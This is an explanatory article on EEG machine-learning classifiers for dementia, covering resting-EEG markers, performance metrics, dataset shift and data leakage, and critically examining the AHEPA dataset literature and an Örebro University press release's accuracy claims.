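# EEG classifiers for dementia and Parkinson's disease: the risks of standalone diagnosis, dataset shift and exposure of patient data

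## How an EEG classifier for dementia is built and tested

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In the 1930s, doctors noticed that brain waves were slower in people with dementia than in healthy people. An EEG classifier is a machine-learning model that uses differences like this to assign a person to a diagnostic group (Alzheimer's disease, another dementia, Parkinson's disease, no disease), usually by computing a score between 0 and 1 from the recording.

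An EEG classifier for dementia can harm patients in three ways. A clinician may treat its score as a diagnosis and skip the examinations that would have found another cause for the symptoms. The classifier may work well in the hospital that supplied its training data but lose accuracy in a clinic where the equipment, patients or diagnostic habits are different, which researchers call dataset shift. And because hospitals have to share recordings for training and testing, someone may be able to trace a recording back to the patient even when the name has been removed.

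### What a resting EEG shows

Most dementia classifiers work from a resting EEG, recorded while the patient sits still with closed eyes. Guo and Lisgaras (2026), in *The use of electroencephalography in neurodegenerative disease and its utility in dementia*, describe the usual clinical recording as an outpatient session of half an hour to an hour, with 19 to 25 electrodes in a standard layout called the 10–20 system. Each electrode picks up a small, changing voltage. Software can measure how much of this signal, or power, falls into each frequency band. From slowest to fastest, the bands are delta (0.5–4 cycles per second, or Hz), theta (4–8 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz), beta (13–25 Hz) and gamma (25–45 Hz). The limits vary slightly between papers, so measurements of power in the same named band are not exactly comparable.

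The alpha rhythm matters most here. Hans Berger, the German psychiatrist who recorded the first human EEG in 1924, found that it appears when people relax with their eyes closed and disappears when they open them. He also saw it slow to about 5 Hz in some people with cognitive deficits, according to *Alpha rhythm and Alzheimer's disease* (Babiloni, Arakaki and colleagues, 2025).

Later studies support Berger's findings. In Alzheimer's disease, delta and theta power rise and alpha power falls. *Linking EEG markers of oscillopathy and default mode network dysfunction*, a review, cites a comparison of 100 patients with 100 healthy controls that found more delta and theta in the patients. In another study, of 117 Alzheimer's patients and 138 controls, theta's share of total power alone separated the two groups with 72.9% accuracy. The slowing also increases over time. According to *Epilepsy and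 EEG abnormalities in neurodegenerative dementias*, the dominant rhythm at the back of the head may stay in the alpha range in early disease, but it later drops into theta and, in advanced stages, into delta. Guo and Lisgaras add that some early cases show no delta slowing at all. This is a problem for screening, where early cases are the most important to detect.

Slowing is a poor guide to which disease a patient has. Parkinson's disease dementia also causes it, often more strongly than Alzheimer's disease does. Guo and Lisgaras cite work that found raised theta power even in people with Parkinson's disease whose cognition was normal. In frontotemporal dementia (FTD, a group of dementias that first affect behaviour, personality or language), the slowing tends to stay at the front and sides of the head. In one group of 24 patients with FTD, 42% kept a normal rhythm at the back. Healthy people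 can show similar changes. Babiloni and colleagues describe an experiment in which one night without sleep lowered alpha and raised delta.

### Why researchers want an EEG test

EEG is attractive for diagnosing dementia more because it is inexpensive and accessible than because it is precise. Doctors can already detect amyloid and tau, the two proteins that form deposits in Alzheimer's disease, with positron emission tomography (PET) scans, spinal-fluid tests and, more recently, blood tests. Belloli, Bruno and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizability of EEG-Based DEMENTIA Classifiers*, argue that scans and spinal-fluid tests cost too much and reach too few people in much of the world, and that blood tests are not yet widely available or systematically validated across populations. EEG equipment is portable, and many clinics already own it. Miltiadous, Ntetska and colleagues (2026), in *The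 AHEPA EEG benchmark*, put the number of people living with dementia at 55 to 57 million. With so many patients, even a moderately accurate test could be useful if it identified who should have a more accurate one.

Clinical guidelines still give EEG a limited role in assessing dementia. Babiloni and colleagues report that the 2024 criteria of the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association omit EEG from the biomarkers for assessing patients. A European task force of 22 experts recommended it at the first step only when doctors suspect that epilepsy or encephalopathy (a general disturbance of brain function) is causing the symptoms. The panel itself would like EEG used more, but for tracking drowsiness and poor concentration, which memory tests miss. It does not propose EEG as a substitute for measuring amyloid or tau.

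### From recording to score

In *A Dataset of Scalp EEG Recordings of Alzheimer's Disease, Frontotemporal Dementia*, Miltiadous, Tzimourta and colleagues (2023) released recordings of 88 people from AHEPA University Hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece: 36 with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy controls. Researchers in the field now usually test their classifiers on this AHEPA dataset, which is listed as ds004504 in the public repository OpenNeuro. A typical Alzheimer's patient in it was recorded for about thirteen and a half minutes by 19 electrodes, each sampling the voltage 500 times a second, for a total of about 7.7 million numbers.

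The software first cleans the recording by filtering out frequencies below 0.5 Hz and above 45 Hz and recalculating each voltage relative to the average of two electrodes behind the ears. Blinks and jaw movements also leave large traces, called artefacts. One program removes half-second stretches with abnormally large swings. A second program uses independent component analysis to separate the 19 channels into 19 underlying components, and the software discards those that look like eye or jaw activity. Another laboratory might choose different settings for each of these steps.

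In *Electroencephalography-based Alzheimer's disease detection using multi-scale information retention transform*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from the cleaned recordings of the Alzheimer's patients and the controls. They kept eight of the 19 channels and cut each recording into two-second segments. They discarded segments with extreme, flat or persistently noisy signals, which left 25,664 of 26,591. From these they picked 50 per person, evenly spaced through the recording.

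The next step turns each segment into a short list of numbers, its features. A very common one is relative band power, the power in one band divided by the total. For alpha it is:

relative alpha power = power in 8–13 Hz ÷ power in 0.5–45 Hz

Five bands give five such numbers per segment. Zhang and colleagues instead used entropies, which measure how irregular or variable the signal is, for a total of 80 features per segment. Other groups skip this step and train a neural network, which can learn its own features from the signal.

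The features then go into a model, in this case a random forest of 200 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no rules to the feature values. In training, an algorithm builds the trees from segments with known diagnoses. The score for a new segment is roughly the share of trees that classify it as Alzheimer's disease.

The classifier gives 50 answers for each patient, one per segment. Zhang and colleagues labelled each patient by majority vote, so a patient with 31 segments classified as Alzheimer's counted as an Alzheimer's case. They also averaged the 50 segment scores into one score for the patient.

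The researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been used for testing. In each round, all segments from one person were in either the training set or the test set (a subject-level split). Otherwise a model can do well by recognising patients from its training data, an error called data leakage. This is still only internal validation, because all the participants came from the same hospital. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines external validation as testing on data from a different place, time or setting in which doctors might use the model.

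### Where the reference diagnosis comes from

To test a classifier, researchers compare its output with a reference diagnosis made by other means. At AHEPA, neurologists diagnosed participants using standard psychiatric and medical manuals and, for Alzheimer's disease, the NINCDS–ADRDA criteria, which are based on the patient's history, examination and cognitive tests. Miltiadous and colleagues list no amyloid or tau results for these participants. Belloli and colleagues also relied on clinical criteria, and they name the lack of systematic biomarker confirmation as a limitation of their study.

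The 2024 American criteria define Alzheimer's disease by amyloid and tau biomarkers, with or without symptoms, so a patient can meet the older clinical criteria without having the disease. Suppose that 100 patients have a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and 20 of them have no amyloid. A perfect detector of the biological disease would flag the other 80, and a study using clinical labels would report that it had missed a fifth of the patients. A classifier that flagged all 100 would score perfectly in the same study and be wrong about 20 people. Accuracy against clinical labels measures agreement with the clinicians who made the diagnoses, so it cannot show that the EEG detects the disease any better than they do.

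Biomarker results are scarce in this field. *Application of machine learning in EEG-based dementia diagnosis* (2025) enrolled 431 people, of whom 91 had detailed biomarker results (77 with Alzheimer's disease and 14 with FTD). In *Application of resting-state EEG theta /alpha power ratio analysis*, all patients with mild cognitive impairment (MCI, a measurable decline that leaves everyday independence largely intact) had a PET scan that showed amyloid. But such a study needs PET scanners, whose scarcity makes EEG attractive.

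The choice of participants is another problem. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a cognitive test with a maximum of 30 points, the AHEPA controls averaged 30, so all of them had full or nearly full marks. The Alzheimer's patients averaged 17.75. A short cognitive test would separate most of these people, but the patients who are hard to diagnose at a memory clinic tend to fall somewhere in between.

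### Measuring performance

The random forest of Zhang and colleagues sorted its 65 participants as follows. A table of this kind is called a confusion matrix.

| Reference diagnosis | Flagged as Alzheimer's disease | Cleared as healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Healthy | 3 | 26 | 29 |
| Total | 33 | 32 | 65 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the classifier flags, here 30 of 36, or 83.3%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it classifies as healthy, here 26 of 29, or 89.7%. In a group this small, a single error changes either figure noticeably. One more false alarm would have lowered specificity by 3.4 points.

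A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill. Here it is 30 of 33, or 90.9%, but more than half of the participants had Alzheimer's disease, and the value falls when the disease is rarer among those tested. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who are well, is 26 of 32, or 81.3%.

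These numbers all depend on where the researchers set the cut-off between ill and well. A lower cut-off catches more patients but raises more false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice should rest on medical grounds. In their example of a model for ovarian tumours, a 10% cut-off means that surgeons accept up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for every cancer they treat properly. A majority vote over EEG segments involves no such weighing of harms.

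The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen well person, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 36 patients and 29 controls there are 1,044 possible pairs, and Zhang and colleagues' AUC of 0.90 means that the patient had the higher score in about 940 of them. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.81 to 0.97. The AUC also depended on which segments were averaged, varying between 0.86 and 0.91 over 20 random draws of 50 segments per person.

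The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although every patient would then appear to be at almost no risk. Calibration measures whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. In a well-calibrated model, about 80 of every 100 people with a score of 0.8 have the disease. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, which matters a great deal to a doctor who reads the score as a probability. Van Calster and colleagues also think there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful, because usefulness depends on the consequences of its errors.

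### When the clinic differs from the training data

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classified the ways in which a clinic's data can differ from the data used to train a model. They wrote about scans, but most of their scheme also applies to EEG. If X is the recording and Y the diagnosis, dataset shift means that the joint distribution P(X, Y) differs between training and use. The remedy depends on which part of the distribution has changed, but this can be hard to find out because recordings in routine use arrive without a reference diagnosis to check the scores against.

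A classifier's inputs may change with how the EEG is recorded and stored, even if the patients stay the same. Belloli and colleagues had recordings from Argentina with 128 electrodes and 2,048 samples a second, and others from São Paulo with 21 electrodes and 200 samples a second. The amplifier can also matter. *Altered rhythmic and arrhythmic electroencephalographic activity during non-rapid eye movement sleep*, a study of people with MCI, found that the recording system affected absolute power over most of the scalp. Some differences in theta and alpha between patients and controls were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the system. The unit of measurement can affect the inputs too. One of the entropies in Zhang and colleagues' classifier shifts by the logarithm of any change in scale, so a file in microvolts instead of volts would move that feature by about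 13.8. They therefore converted every recording to volts.

Opening the eyes changes brain activity. *State sensitivity and five-year longitudinal stability of resting-state EEG biomarker candidates* reports that, in healthy adults, relative alpha power at the back of the head was 0.453 with eyes closed and 0.190 with eyes open. A classifier trained on eyes-closed recordings to treat low alpha power as a sign of Alzheimer's disease could well score a healthy person with open eyes as likely to have the disease. Filters and standard protocols reduce problems of this kind, but only those that researchers have anticipated.

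Prevalence shift, a change in how common the disease is, can occur even when patients and healthy people each produce the same sorts of recording as before. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 55% of the people had Alzheimer's disease. Suppose a clinic uses a model trained on such a group, but only 10% of its own patients have the disease. Even if the model was perfectly calibrated in training, its probabilities will be too high. By Bayes' rule, a score of 0.60 in the original group corresponds to a probability of about 0.12 in the clinic. This correction is simple, but it works only if the clinic knows its own disease frequency and the recordings within each group have not changed. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on early esophageal cancer, notes that prevalence shift also affects the choice of cut-off and how researchers assess performance.

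Diagnostic criteria can also change, so that the same recording would get a different label. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift. Their examples concern labels that experts assign by looking at an image, while a dementia diagnosis comes mostly from outside the EEG, but a change in criteria has the same effect. A hospital that moves from the older clinical rules to the 2024 biomarker criteria will remove some patients from the Alzheimer's group and add some people without symptoms. A model trained on the old labels will keep reproducing the old rules. Castro and colleagues see no clear technical fix, and a hospital may have to relabel at least part of its data.

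Two further kinds of shift concern the patients. The population may differ in age, sex or habits, or the same disease may appear differently in the brain, which Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift. For example, patients at a memory clinic that sees people early in their illness may have the same disease as those in the training data but still have an alpha rhythm in the normal range.

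## Alzheimer's classifiers that recognised patients instead of disease

Dataset shift can make a classifier fail at a different clinic, but some Alzheimer's classifiers would fail even on new patients at the clinic that supplied their training data. Their reported accuracy does not reflect this because researchers tested them on people who also had recordings in the training set.

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, showed how large the resulting error can be. They used recordings from a memory clinic in Santa Monica, California. Forty-nine people had dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, and the other 49 had subjective cognitive impairment, meaning they had come to the clinic with memory complaints but did not meet the criteria for MCI. A panel of dementia specialists had diagnosed everyone without using the EEG. The recordings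 used 19 electrodes and lasted five minutes, with the eyes open. The researchers cut each recording into two-second segments, about 150 per person.

As the classifier, they used an unchanged neural network from a published study of Parkinson's disease. They did not tune it for Alzheimer's disease, because they wanted to measure the effect of the test procedure, not build a good classifier.

The researchers first tested this network by assigning EEG segments to the training and test sets at random, regardless of whose they were, and it classified 99.8% of the test segments correctly. When they instead split the data by subject, so that nobody in the test set had contributed to training, accuracy fell to 53.0% (95% interval 43.1% to 64.8%). Half of the people had Alzheimer's disease, so guessing would have scored 50%.

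Both evaluations used the same people, recordings and network. Only the division into training and test data differed, and it accounts for the whole 47-point gap. A clinic that adopted this classifier because of the 99.8% result would get predictions little better than chance for new patients.

### How a network can memorise a patient

Brookshire and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation for the random split, so each test set contained a tenth of the segments. About 135 of a person's 150 segments went into the training set and 15 into the test set. Nearly everyone in the test set was therefore also in the training set.

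EEG segments from one person resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. Miltiadous and colleagues list some of the reasons: how well the electrodes conduct, the pattern of noise in the recording, and the person's baseline rhythms. Together these traits can identify the person, and they may have nothing to do with dementia.

Training adjusts the network to make fewer errors on the training segments. Because a person's diagnosis is the same in all 150 segments, the network can reduce its errors by linking each of the 98 signatures to a label, without finding anything that the 49 patients have in common. It can then use a recording's combination of rhythm and noise to decide whether to label it "Alzheimer's".

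Recognising patients works almost perfectly on a random test set, because every segment comes from a person whose signature the network has already learned to link to a diagnosis. For a new patient, the network's answer depends on which of the 98 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, the patient happens to resemble. Such a network could still score highly on randomly split segments if the 98 diagnoses were assigned at random, even though the labels would then be unrelated to disease.

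Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, tested this mechanism directly. Using recordings of 33 people with major depression and 30 without, they trained a classifier only to identify which person a segment came from. They then looked up the diagnosis of the person it named, which separated depressed from healthy people with an AUC of 1.000, although the classifier had been trained without any diagnoses.

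An ordinary depression classifier also reached an AUC of 1.000 per person with randomly split segments, compared with 0.959 with a subject-level split. Over ten repeats, the AUC per segment varied less with the leaky random split, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 compared with 0.045 for the subject-level split. A narrow error margin can therefore make an inflated result look more reliable.

The shortcut is weaker when the label changes within a person. Brookshire and colleagues repeated their comparison with recordings from 14 people with epilepsy, where the task was to find the segments containing a seizure. Every patient had segments with and without seizures, so recognising the patient did not reveal the label. Accuracy still dropped from 79.1% to 65.1% under a subject-level split, possibly because seizures look different in each patient and the network had learned each patient's version.

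The size of the error also depends on the model. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, 2026) compared six models on recordings from 121 children, about half of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. One was a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups of data points. It used band power, and its score fell from 90.0% to 65.6% when the researchers split the data by child. The score of a small neural network that used the raw signal fell only from 75.2% to 72.7%.

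Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude that hand-made spectral features are highly vulnerable to this kind of leak and that networks trained on raw signals are not. The Santa Monica result contradicts the second claim, because its network also used raw signals and lost 47 points. Training may explain the difference. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman stopped training once results on held-back data no longer improved, whereas Brookshire and colleagues ran all 70 passes through the data, which leaves more opportunity to memorise.

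### How common the error is

Brookshire and colleagues also examined 63 papers that used deep learning on EEG to identify psychiatric or neurological conditions. Only 17 (27%) clearly split the data by subject, keeping all of each person's segments in either the training set or the test set. Another 39 split by segment, three did both in different analyses, and four were unclear. Two of the eight papers on Alzheimer's disease and two of the seven on Parkinson's disease split only by subject. The Parkinson's study that supplied the network for the experiment had split by segment.

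The 27% is a rough figure. The search was not exhaustive, and the researchers counted a paper as splitting by segment if it described segments but did not mention keeping the people in the training and test sets separate. Some of those studies may have kept them separate without reporting it. Some of the researchers also work for SPARK Neuro, a New York EEG company that could benefit if readers come to distrust other groups' results. That is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and there is plenty. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) compares five ways of dividing the data across more than 100,000 trained models, including models for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and also recommends splitting by person for diagnosis.

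The same pattern appears in Alzheimer's research outside EEG. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 deep-learning studies, most of which used brain scans. Accuracies ranged from 66% to 90% in studies with a confirmed subject-level split and from 95% to 99% in those with a high risk of leakage. One study reported both kinds of test on its own data, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 66% with the subject-level split.

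Young and colleagues report that the share of studies using high-risk methods fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier figure represents two of only three studies. They also explain that inflated performance figures matter more now because a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease can lead to treatment with lecanemab or donanemab, and 10–40% of patients on such drugs develop abnormalities visible on brain scans.

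### Leaks that remain after a split by person

A study can keep all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set and still leak information between the two. The most damaging leak probably comes from feature selection, in which researchers compute many features and keep those that best separate the groups.

Wang, Madarasingha and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Safe Empirical Benchmarking of EEG-Based Machine Learning Pipelines for Dementia Classification*, computed 1,596 features for each segment of the AHEPA recordings. If none of these features were related to the disease, about 80 would still appear to differ between patients and controls by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold. A researcher who selects those 80 using all 65 patients and controls, before holding people out for testing, has already used the test people's diagnoses. The selected features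 fit each held-out person partly because that person's data helped select them, so the classifier looks accurate even though the features are unrelated to the disease.

The remedy is to select the features again for each person held out. Wang and colleagues held out one person, chose the 100 best features using data from the other 64 people, trained the model on those 64, and tested it on the person held out. They repeated this for each person. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) gives the same rule for choosing electrodes as for choosing features.

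Normalisation, which puts features on a common scale, can also leak information about test patients into training. One of the AHEPA studies scaled its features by the lowest and highest values in the entire dataset. If the highest value belongs to a test patient, that patient has influenced the training data and is no longer entirely new to the model. The effect is probably smaller because the scaling doesn't reveal the patient's diagnosis.

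Researchers can also try many settings and report whichever does best on the test people, which even careful groups find hard to avoid with a small public dataset. Wang and colleagues kept every calculation inside the training data, but they compared more than 25 versions of their procedure on the same 65 people. The versions scored between 76.9% and 87.7%, and they recommend the best one. Their last improvement, from 86.15% to 87.69%, amounts to one more person classified correctly, and they warn readers not to make much of such small differences. The 87.69% is probably slightly optimistic too, because it is the highest of many scores on the same people.

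### Forty-six studies of the same 88 people

The AHEPA dataset lets researchers see how leaks affect a whole literature. For their 2026 review, Miltiadous and colleagues searched in August 2025 for journal papers that had used it to train classifiers, and collected 46. Two researchers rated each paper on seven criteria and settled disagreements by discussion. These criteria determine which of three tiers a paper belongs to.

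| Criterion | What the study must do | Tier if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Keep each person's data in either the training set or the test set | 3 |
| C2 | Choose features, normalise and tune on training data only | 3 |
| C3 | Divide the recording into clearly defined segments | 2 |
| C4 | Describe the cleaning of the EEG well enough for others to repeat it | 2 |
| C5 | Describe the test procedure well enough for others to reconstruct it | 3 |
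| C6 | Keep a person's segments as separate examples instead of averaging them beforehand | 2 |
| C7 | Test on several different divisions of the people, not just one | 2 |

Tier 1, the strictest, requires a study to meet all seven criteria. Miltiadous and colleagues placed 12 studies in tier 1, 12 in tier 2 and 22 in tier 3.

Mean accuracy in distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls was higher in tiers with weaker tests, at 82.11% in tier 1, 89% in tier 2 and 97.07% in tier 3. One tier 3 study reported 100%. Another reached 95.38% when tested on one held-out person at a time, but it appears to have first ranked its features by their correlation with the diagnosis across the whole dataset, including the person held out.

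Weak testing also changed which type of model looked best. Across all 46 studies, convolutional networks and hybrid models had the highest average accuracy, at about 91%. In tier 1, traditional methods such as support vector machines had the highest average, 85.3%, although this rests on only two studies. A hospital that compared products by their published accuracy could choose the model that is best at memorising patients.

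### Problems in the review

Miltiadous and colleagues are not neutral judges, because several of them created the AHEPA dataset, which they recommend as the reference for measuring new methods. They also placed their own model, DICE-Net, in tier 1. Miltiadous, the review's lead author, co-authored two other tier 1 studies and so contributed to a quarter of the tier. The scores give little sign that the reviewers were promoting their own models, since DICE-Net reached 83.28%, close to the tier's average, and one of the other two reached 79.45%. The reviewers' interest in the dataset's reputation is a more serious concern, because it gives them a reason to play down its limits.

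Some tier assignments do not follow the stated rules. A study with 96.15% accuracy failed only C7, which should put it in tier 2, but it is in tier 3. Another study is in tier 2 although the review lists its split as segment-level, the error C1 is meant to catch. A third failed C7 for using random splits, even though it repeated them 100 times and C7 requires only ten repetitions, while a study with 1,000 repetitions passed.

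The review also contains errors in its counts and labels. The text refers to six criteria in one place and to 47 papers in another. It gives 13 studies for a tier that contains 12. A summary table reports accuracies of 86.53% overall and 75.18% in tier 1 for telling Alzheimer's disease from FTD, but elsewhere the review gives these figures for telling FTD from healthy controls.

Because the review lists the accuracy of nearly every study, a reader can recalculate the averages for Alzheimer's disease against controls.

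| Tier | Mean accuracy reported | Mean of the accuracies listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.11% | 82.6% |
| 2 | 89% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 97.07% | 97.2% |

Adding a study with 76.9% accuracy, which the review places in tier 2, gives exactly the reported 82.11% and would also account for the thirteenth study. The result for Alzheimer's disease against FTD has a similar fault. Two tier 1 studies list an accuracy for this task, 60% and 72.88%, which average 66.4%, but the review reports 71.44%. Replacing the 60% with 70%, the same study's result for FTD against controls, gives the review's figure.

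These mistakes matter to anyone using the review's figures as precise benchmarks, but they do not overturn its main finding. Moving the two misplaced studies to their correct tiers changes the averages by about a point at most, and tier 3 remains more than ten points above the other two. The gap between tiers 1 and 2 is much less certain, because it shrinks from seven points to three when recalculated and was not statistically significant in the review's own analysis.

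The review alone cannot prove that leakage caused the higher scores, since the 46 studies also differ in their features, models and cleaning methods. In their experiment, Brookshire and colleagues isolated the effect of leakage by changing only the data split.

### Whether EEG carries any signal

The 53% result from Santa Monica does not establish that EEG contains no information about Alzheimer's disease, or that classifiers had only ever relied on memorised signatures. The experiment was not designed to test this, and several of its features made classification harder. The network came from research on another disease and had not been tuned. Ninety-eight people is a small sample for training a neural network on raw signals. The patients had their eyes open, which weakens the alpha rhythm, and the comparison group also had memory complaints. The interval extends to 64.8%, so the result does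 not exclude a modest ability to detect the disease. However, the patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group, which could have made the groups easier to tell apart, and the network still did no better than chance.

The better evidence comes from studies that tested properly and still detected disease. In the AHEPA data, a classifier that labelled everyone as having Alzheimer's disease would be right for 36 of 65 people, or 55%. Wang and colleagues classified 57 of the 65 correctly (95% interval 78.5% to 95.4%), and the random forest of Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, got 56 right. The average in tier 1 of the review is also far above 55%. For depression, Ugail and colleagues still obtained an AUC of 0.959 after closing the leak. A score inflated by a leak can't show how much a classifier detects, but the classifier may still detect some signs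 of disease.

The signal is hard to measure precisely with so few people. In a study of 65 people, an accuracy of 82% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Tier 1 results range from 64% to 91.25%, and much of the ranking within that range could be luck. All 46 studies analyse the same 88 people, so they do not independently confirm one another, and anything unusual about those people will appear in every study.

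### Clear patients and very healthy controls

The people in the AHEPA dataset are unusual in ways that make classification easier. *Evaluating EEG complexity and spectral signatures in Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia* reports that all 29 controls scored 30 out of 30 on the MMSE. The Alzheimer's patients averaged 17.75 with a standard deviation of 4.5, which puts their mean more than two and a half standard deviations below the controls' score.

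A doctor could ignore the EEG and flag everyone who scored below 30. This rule would clear all 29 controls and miss only patients with full marks, if there were any. It would very likely beat every EEG classifier in tier 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EEG, because the doctors had used cognitive tests to make the diagnoses. But it shows that 82% accuracy on these people is no evidence that EEG adds anything to what a memory clinic already does.

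The patients were also well past the stage at which a diagnosis is difficult. *EEG features associated with Alzheimer's disease and Frontotemporal dementia* gives a median disease duration of 25 months, with half of the patients between 24 and 28.5 months. According to *Sink-index*, none of the participants reported any other illness. At a memory clinic, some patients have depression or have had a stroke, and many take medicines that affect the EEG. AHEPA includes no such cases, so a classifier trained on it did not learn from them, and its accuracy was measured without them.

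All the recordings come from one hospital and one model of EEG machine, a Nihon Kohden 2100. If a classifier relies on a quirk of that machine or of how the hospital records patients, a subject-level split will not reveal it, because the quirk is in both the training and test data. Miltiadous and colleagues acknowledge that even rigorous testing within one dataset does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere, and they call for tests across hospitals and equipment.

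They are more optimistic about clinical use. They take the 80–85% accuracy of the strict studies as a sign that EEG could be an inexpensive screening tool, and name stand-alone screening for early dementia as the long-term goal. The AHEPA data cannot support that use, because early screening means finding people whose symptoms are still slight, and the dataset has almost no one between clear dementia and a perfect test score. The Santa Monica comparison was closer to clinical reality, because both groups had come to a clinic worried about their memory. Its result was indistinguishable from guessing, though the comparison had the weaknesses already described.

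Accuracy also falls when the comparison group is ill. Wang and colleagues reported 87.69% accuracy in distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls, but 77.97% in distinguishing it from FTD, where labelling everyone as Alzheimer's would score 61%. Accuracy was 70.45% for distinguishing all three groups.

Overall accuracy can hide errors that fall mostly on one group of patients. One of the tier 1 studies in the review, whose classifier passed all seven criteria, reported 72.88% accuracy for telling the two dementias apart. The classifier recognised 94% of the Alzheimer's patients but only 39% of those with FTD, so it would have misdiagnosed 14 of the 23 patients with FTD.

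## Two dementia models announced as reliable and privacy-safe

On 27 November 2025, Örebro University in Sweden publicised accuracy figures from the AHEPA recordings in a press release, *New AI technology can provide rapid and reliable dementia diagnosis* (2025). It describes two classifiers that the university's researchers developed with colleagues in Britain, Australia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. According to the release, the first can tell "almost flawlessly" whether a person is sick or healthy, and the second reaches over 97% accuracy and lets healthcare providers train a model together without sharing patient data. The release calls the technology a rapid, low-cost and privacy-safe tool for early diagnosis and anticipates testing at home.

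The release does not mention that both papers rely entirely on the 88 people recorded at AHEPA. Neither paper tested its model on recordings made at home or with a portable headset, and neither included anyone with mild cognitive impairment, the group that matters most for early diagnosis. The second model is smaller than a megabyte and would fit on a portable device, but this does not show that it would work on recordings from one.

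### The "almost flawless" classifier

Khan, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable and efficient deep learning framework for EEG-based diagnosis*, cut each recording into half-overlapping six-second segments. They trained a neural network to classify each segment from its relative power in six frequency bands, averaged over all 19 electrodes. It labelled 99.74% of segments correctly when distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, and 99.80% when distinguishing both dementias, combined into one group, from healthy people. Accuracy was 80.34% when it had to distinguish the two dementias and healthy people as three separate groups.

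The press release reports nearly flawless separation of sick from healthy, but a heading just below gives the certainty for the same task as 80%, which is the accuracy for distinguishing three groups. All of these figures are per EEG segment, not per person. The release also says the algorithms detect long-term changes in the signals, although neither model analyzes more than six seconds of EEG at a time.

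Miltiadous and colleagues put this study in the weakest tier of their review. They concluded that Khan and colleagues had split the data by segment, normalised the features before the split, and not described their test clearly enough for others to reconstruct it. The paper confirms that the features were normalised before the split. Khan and colleagues write that they used 80%, 10% and 10% of "the total data set" for training, validation and testing, but they don't specify whether they divided people or segments. The proportions are also doubtful, because recordings of about 13 minutes from 88 people would give some 23,000 segments, and the test set has 4,579, which is closer to 20%.

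The results suggest that the review is right about the split. In Khan and colleagues' five-fold test, accuracy for Alzheimer's disease against healthy controls was between 99.82% and 99.92% in every fold. With a split by person, each fold would hold about 13 people, and misclassifying one of them would lower the fold's accuracy by about eight points. In the three-group task, the five folds differed by only 0.15 points. Folds almost never agree this closely unless they are random samples of segments from the same patients.

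Leakage may not fully explain the near-perfect score. When Khan and colleagues repeated their procedure with the standard band limits, accuracy for Alzheimer's disease against healthy controls was only 76.36%. If the network had just been memorising people, it should have been able to do so with the standard bands too. The near-perfect score appeared when they redrew the bands above 8 Hz, with alpha from 8 to 16 Hz, a new band they call "zaeta" from 16 to 24 Hz, and beta from 24 to 30 Hz. It is hard to see why this change should make a mediocre classifier almost perfect. Something between 16 and 30 Hz apparently distinguished nearly all the patients' segments from nearly all the healthy ones. It could be a sign of disease, but a difference in how the researchers processed the two sets of files would have the same effect. The strict studies of the same recordings found no such jump, and their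 accuracy averages about 82%.

The three-group results appear to contain a labelling error, which the group sizes may explain. The paper reports that the network correctly classified every frontotemporal segment but only 35% of the healthy ones, and labelled 712 healthy segments as Alzheimer's disease. That is hard to reconcile with the two-group task, in which it misclassified only seven healthy segments.

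| Task | Alzheimer's segments | Frontotemporal segments | Healthy segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups | 1,876 | 1,597 | 1,106 |
| Both dementias against healthy | 2,983 with FTD included | (about 1,107 by subtraction) | 1,596 |

Khan and colleagues seem to have swapped the names of the healthy and FTD groups in the three-group results. AHEPA has more healthy people than people with FTD, so the larger number should belong to the healthy group, as it does in the second row. If the names were swapped, the network separated healthy people from patients almost perfectly but correctly classified only 35% of the FTD segments, labelling most of the rest as Alzheimer's disease. Khan and colleagues attribute the low figure to the imbalance between the groups. But when they balanced the groups with artificial examples, the figure rose only to 58% and overall accuracy fell to 77.45%. The balanced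 test set has 1,876 segments in every group, so it must include some of the artificial examples.

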